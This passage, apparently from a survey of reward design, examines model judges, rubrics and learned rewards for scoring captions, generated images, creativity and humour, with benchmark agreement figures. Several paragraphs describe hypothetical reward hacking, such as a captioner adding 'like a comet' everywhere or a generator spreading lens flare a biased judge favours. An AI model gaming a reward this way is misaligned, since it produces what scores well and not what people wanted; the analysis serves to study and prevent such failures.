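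They recommend GRPO when developers are unsure of a reward. But always producing the exact sentence was the best possible policy under this reward, and at 2 billion parameters GRPO was the slowest of the three methods to reach a high reward. At least some of its resistance therefore came from slower learning, which would be a disadvantage if the reward measured the right thing.

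## 2025 and 2026: model judges and the scoring of creativity

Witty captions and original pictures have no single correct answer to be scored against, so many developers propose replacing the hand-written reward formula with a model judge, a general vision-language model that grades the output. The judge receives the photograph as well as the caption, so it can accept "disc" for "frisbee", and a developer can tell it who the caption is for. Supporters expect it to recognise relevance and creativity in outputs that don't resemble any reference text.

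### Grades, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest method is to grade one output at a time. The judge can give a mark out of ten, or the developer can use the probability that it answers yes to a question:

$$s(x,y)=P\left(\text{yes}\mid y,\ \text{“Does this figure show } x\text{?”}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the picture. This second version is called VQAScore. A developer can also show the judge two outputs and ask which is better, as Pref-GRPO did to calculate its win rates.

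The third method is a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. The invented rubric below scores captions of the leaping dog on four yes-or-no questions, with a point for each yes.

| Caption | True? | Describes the action? | Reads as a sentence? | Unexpected wording? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog jumps for a frisbee" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "A dog sits by a bench" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
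| "Dog frisbee tree bench" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "A border collie plucks the disc out of the air" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

This ranks the captions much better than the noun count did. But "A dog jumps for a frisbee like a comet" would also get 4 points, and a captioner could learn to add "like a comet" to every caption about a moving object. Comparing captions for the same photograph, instead of grading each separately, helps a little because a phrase they all contain gives none of them an advantage. The phrase can still spread from one photograph to the next, though.

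A rubric is partly a hand-written reward, since someone chose the questions and decided how much each one counts. Developers can instead learn these weights from data. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) describes VisionReward as breaking visual quality down into yes-or-no checks and learning a weight for each from people's choices between pictures. Its score is $\sum_j w_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the answer to check $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The learned weights can correct a bad trade-off between two checks, but a quality that none of the checks covers still doesn't count toward the score.

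Marjit and colleagues' own judge writes new questions for each picture. It first uses the prompt to write questions about whether the picture matches it. It then lists the objects and relations in the picture and writes questions about possible faults in them. The researchers trained the judge on 250,000 examples from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, without any human ratings, so the larger model now largely determines which questions the judge asks. The researchers still chose the two categories of question, match to the prompt and image quality, and neither covers originality.

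*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. To score how well a picture matches the prompt, one procedure adds points for each question the picture passes and another deducts points for errors. To score beauty, the judge compares the picture with fixed anchors instead of choosing a number freely. The judge also gives reasons for its scores, so a person can check whether a deduction was fair.

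### How often judges agree with people

The evidence for judges is strongest on relevance. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well 800 generated pictures matched their prompts. VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for METEOR, 0.33 for SPICE and 0.28 for CLIPScore. When the same judge instead wrote and answered multiple-choice questions about each prompt, the correlation fell to 0.66. Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't always improve it, though Kamath and colleagues found that it helped on GenEval 2.

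Those pictures came from five early generators, whose mistakes are often obvious. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from the outputs of recent models. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating pictures, editing them, producing text and pictures together (as in an illustrated story), and reasoning about images. The table gives the share of picture-generation pairs on which each scorer agreed with the human majority.

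| Scorer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

ImageReward, which many projects have used as a reward or a held-out metric, did barely better on these pairs than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Human annotators agreed with one another 95.3 per cent of the time.

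The gap between people and judges partly results from how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. Nine model judges first compared each pair in both orders. The researchers discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90 per cent of the verdicts agreed, which made the test harder for models. Three professional annotators compared the rest. The researchers then dropped the pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner, about half of those remaining, which made people look more consistent than they are.

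Both filters matter for anyone who wants to use a judge as a reward. The first also removed pairs on which nearly all the judges made the same mistake, and adding a second judge to the reward would not fix a mistake the judges share. The second removed outputs that people of different tastes would rank differently, and these probably include much of the creative work.

Training can improve a judge considerably. *MJ1* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had averaged 58.5 per cent in Hu and colleagues' tests, and reached 77.0 per cent, above Gemini 3 Pro. The reward was a sum of terms for format, correctness and consistency. A simple verifiable reward therefore helped to produce a judge for tasks that have no such reward.

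### Single grades and comparisons

Judges tend to be more reliable when they compare two outputs than when they grade one. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models both ways and measured their agreement with human choices. Comparing instead of grading raised Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement from 49.1 to 60.5 per cent on generated pictures and from 58.3 to 83.7 per cent on one set of edited pictures. UnifiedReward, which had already been trained as a scorer, fell from 75.0 to 73.3 per cent on those edits, although the paper describes the advantage of comparison as universal.

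Single grades also changed more than comparisons when Li and colleagues reran the judge on identical inputs. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On one set of editing prompts, alpha was 0.52 for grades and 0.66 for comparisons, both well below the 1 that a fixed rule would score.

The way the question is put to a model judge greatly affects its accuracy. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge declared one in nearly 40 per cent of the cases where people saw a clear winner, and it chose the right picture only 54.9 per cent of the time. Forcing it to choose raised this to 83.9 per cent. Judges can also favour whichever picture comes first, so the researchers ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie if the answers conflict.

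They then ranked seven image-editing models and compared the results with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The ranking from single grades correlated with LMArena's at 0.36, and the ranking from comparisons correlated at 0.86. This result is less informative than the tests on individual pairs because the two rankings used different judges and covered few models. The single grades came from GPT-4.1 and were mostly taken from other researchers' reports, while Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons. With only seven models, one misplaced model can change the correlation noticeably.

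### From leaderboard to reward

Li and colleagues chose a 32-billion-parameter judge for their final leaderboard. Its ranking of systems on basic edits had a correlation of 0.87 with LMArena's, but it agreed with people on only 68.0 per cent of individual pairs. A judge can get many pairs wrong and still rank systems well because a leaderboard averages over thousands of verdicts.

Suppose that people prefer system A's picture to system B's for 60 per cent of prompts, and that the judge picks the picture people prefer 68 per cent of the time, with errors at random. The judge then prefers A for

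$$0.6\times0.68+0.4\times0.32=0.536$$

of prompts. Over 2,000 prompts, a lead of that size puts A ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

In training, a judge's consistent bias is more dangerous than random errors, and a leaderboard may not reveal it. If a judge always prefers pictures with lens flare, and every system adds lens flare to one picture in ten, no system gains an advantage and the ranking stays correct. But if training compares eight pictures from one of these systems for each prompt, 57 per cent of the groups will contain at least one with lens flare, and a picture with lens flare will win, so training would make lens flare more common in every round.

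Hu and colleagues found two weaknesses that make this a real problem. Judges agreed with people up to 12 per cent less often when both outputs came from the same model than when they came from different ones, and GRPO compares only outputs from the same model. In the reasoning task, judges also strongly favoured answers with images. Their accuracy was 27.7 to 49.3 percentage points higher when people preferred an answer with images than when people preferred one with text alone. A model trained on such a judge would probably learn to add pictures to its reasoning whether or not they helped.

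Some evidence also supports using judges to select outputs. Hu and colleagues used different scorers for best-of-n sampling and measured the results on four other benchmarks. Scorers with higher agreement on their test generally picked better outputs. But best-of-n sampling doesn't change the generator, so it doesn't test the scorer on outputs that a model has learned to produce because they score well. Hong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested model judges more directly by using them in training. The results were promising, but other models did most of the grading.

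### What judges and people weigh

A model judge can agree with people about which image is better overall while giving different weight to the image's individual qualities. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) looked for such differences. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models rated the same pairs.

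People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude's overall ratings correlated strongly with that attribute, but less strongly than people's did with style and artefacts. A generator trained with such a judge as its reward would be rewarded more for including every requested object, and less for a convincing style, than the people in this study would have wanted.

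Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that people's ratings of different attributes were more closely related than GPT-4o's. They take this as a sign that people reason about pictures in a more connected way. It could also be a halo effect, in which someone who likes a picture rates it higher on every attribute. In that case, GPT-4o's less closely related ratings might be more accurate.

They say the models align well with people overall, but GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 with people's, slightly below the 0.50 for the much smaller PickScore. Only one person rated each pair, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch with people's ratings is model error and how much is ordinary disagreement between people. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

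In a separate test, the researchers rendered 50,000 human bodies from a 3D model, half of them with joints in impossible positions. People easily identified the distorted bodies, but multimodal models had much more trouble learning to. A general judge might therefore miss the malformed bodies that Hong and colleagues saw, unless it included a question about such faults, as ArtifactReward does.

### A reward for creative chairs

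Researchers often assess the creativity of pictures with scores designed to measure other qualities. The creativity metrics in *A Creative Agent is Worth a 64-Token Template* (2026) include VQAScore, PickScore and ImageReward. These measure match to the prompt and general appeal, so a picture of an attractive but ordinary chair could score well on all three.

In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) instead built a reward for creativity and trained an image generator on it. They divided an object's creativity into geometry (its shape), material, and texture (its surface colours and patterns). Five people with more than four years of design training compared pairs of pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases, choosing the more creative picture on each of these three aspects and overall. There were 25 pictures of each object, including five ordinary ones.

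Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, a smaller open model, made the same comparisons. Gemma 3 then labelled 5,000 more pairs. Han and colleagues trained CREward on those labels, not directly on human preferences. CREward is a small network on top of a frozen image encoder, and they trained it with the same kind of loss as other preference reward models.

The table's first three numeric columns are rank correlations from the study. The first compares individual experts with one another, and the next two compare each model with the experts' average.

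| Creativity | Between experts | Gemini | CREward | Another expert (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Han and colleagues point out that Gemini agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another. That comparison favours the model, because an average of five people is steadier than any one of them. If two experts' ratings correlate at $r$, a further expert's ratings should have a correlation with the average of $k$ experts of about

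$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}},$$

which gives the last column. By this estimate, Gemini did about as well as another expert on geometry and material and better on texture, but worse on overall creativity. CREward was well behind on geometry, which mattered most to the experts' overall verdict.

To use CREward as a training reward, Han and colleagues generated ordinary pictures of the five objects and fine-tuned the generator to minimise

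$$\mathcal{L}=-f(\hat{x}_0)+\lambda\,\lVert\hat{\epsilon}-\epsilon\rVert^2.$$

Here $f(\hat{x}_0)$ is the creativity score of the network's estimate of the finished picture. The second term is the generator's original training loss, the error in predicting the noise $\epsilon$ in a picture, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Like a KL penalty, this term helps preserve the generator's ability to draw a normal chair.

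The training changes only a small set of added weights, which work as a slider. For example, a user can turn up the creativity of a chair's material and stop when the chair is strange enough. The sliders also worked on objects that were not in the training set. Users could combine several sliders, but raising one kind of creativity often changed another.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that CREward gives more weight to novelty than to usefulness and can give high scores to pictures that make little sense, because they assumed that every picture in their training comparisons met a minimum standard of quality. They recommend adding a measure of value, such as CLIP, when quality is uncertain, but a designer would then again have to set the trade-off between novelty and value.

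CREward may be safer for choosing pictures than for training a generator. In one trial, Han and colleagues scored 1,500 pictures and gave the top 30 for each kind of creativity to an industrial designer, who used some as inspiration for a handbag and a vase. If a meaningless shape had scored highly, the designer could have ignored it.

### Which caption is funnier?

The *New Yorker* caption contest has given researchers a large supply of human judgements about humour. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and readers send in suggestions, often several thousand. Researchers first tried to find the funny ones with formulas. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) ranked captions separately by originality, sentiment, concreteness, grammaticality and other features, then had crowd workers compare the top captions from each ranking.

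Later work gives a language model two captions and asks which one people found funnier. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains language models with rewards for creative association, includes a prompt describing a cartoon with a hot-dog vendor on top of a pyramid and a man below handing a hot dog to a woman. One caption is "I'll admit, the grill marks really could pass for hieroglyphs." The other says that the hot dog is of course kosher, given who built the pyramid. The choice can be hard because both captions are grammatical and fit the scene, so it depends on which joke works better. The model reads a description instead of seeing the drawing, so this is a text-only test of a multimodal task.

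According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70 per cent of the time. The crowd ratings behind such comparisons use three levels, from unfunny to funny, and some captions have only a few dozen ratings, so some of the model's "errors" may involve captions that were nearly tied. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* uses a harder version, in which the model must find one of the ten best captions among others ranked 1,000th to 1,009th.

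*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) found that the models of the time were worse than people at matching captions to cartoons, ranking captions and explaining the jokes. It still suggested using the ranking models as feedback to train a caption-writing model. The contest data would test such a reward only on jokes that people wrote to amuse other people, whereas the caption-writing model would learn to produce jokes that the ranking model scores highly. If the ranking model overrated puns, for instance, the caption-writing model would produce puns for every cartoon.

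### When the raters change their minds

Experts disagree about creative work, as the designers did about texture, and the same person may give a different rating a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this change in ratings of research ideas. The study used only text, but it tested whether a system tuned to one round of ratings still does better in the next, which also matters for pictures and captions.

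The researchers recruited 63 scientists at Duke University. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, every scientist rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, though the scientists didn't know it would be repeated. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and also rated it on eight criteria, including originality and clarity.

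Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first set of ratings. They adjusted its scores on each criterion to match people's, then learned how much each criterion contributed to overall quality. They used the tuned judge to choose six ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100.

The ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the score of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the researchers found a loss of 0.16 points and concluded that tuning to the first round brought no lasting benefit.

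The data don't fully support this conclusion. The rise for the repeated idea was not statistically significant (P = 0.12), so it may have been chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to +0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 points is also possible. The correction relied on one repeated idea per scientist, and individual ratings were noisy enough that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be ordinary inconsistency. Ratings of a published human idea may also drift differently from ratings of the machine's ideas. The study leaves open whether the gain was real, but it shows that an apparent gain of this size can't be trusted without a control.

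### Averages and personal taste

Noisy or conflicting ratings can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each criterion contributed to the scientists' overall ratings. If the same is true of creative work, a reward could learn the relative importance of originality and clarity even if raters became more generous or stricter.

Averaging also helps. If any two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

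$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

In Han and colleagues' study, the experts' texture ratings correlate at $r=0.46$, so the average of five experts has a reliability of 0.81. With a correlation of 0.20, averaging five raters gives a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.80 takes 16 raters. Low agreement therefore still allows a usable target, but more raters are needed to obtain it.

The formula assumes that raters share an underlying opinion and differ from it at random, but people may like different things. Suppose everyone gives a plain caption 6 out of 10, while half of them give a strange one 10 and the other half give it 1. The strange caption averages 5.5, so a reward based on averages is higher for the plain one. Showing each person the caption they prefer would give an average of 8.

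In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed pairs of winners and losers cannot capture such differences, and propose reward models that accept a preference stated in ordinary words. Someone could then ask for dry humour and no puns, and the judge would grade captions accordingly. The policy could still exploit how the judge scores dry humour, and one person's ratings would be a noisier check on those scores than a panel's average.
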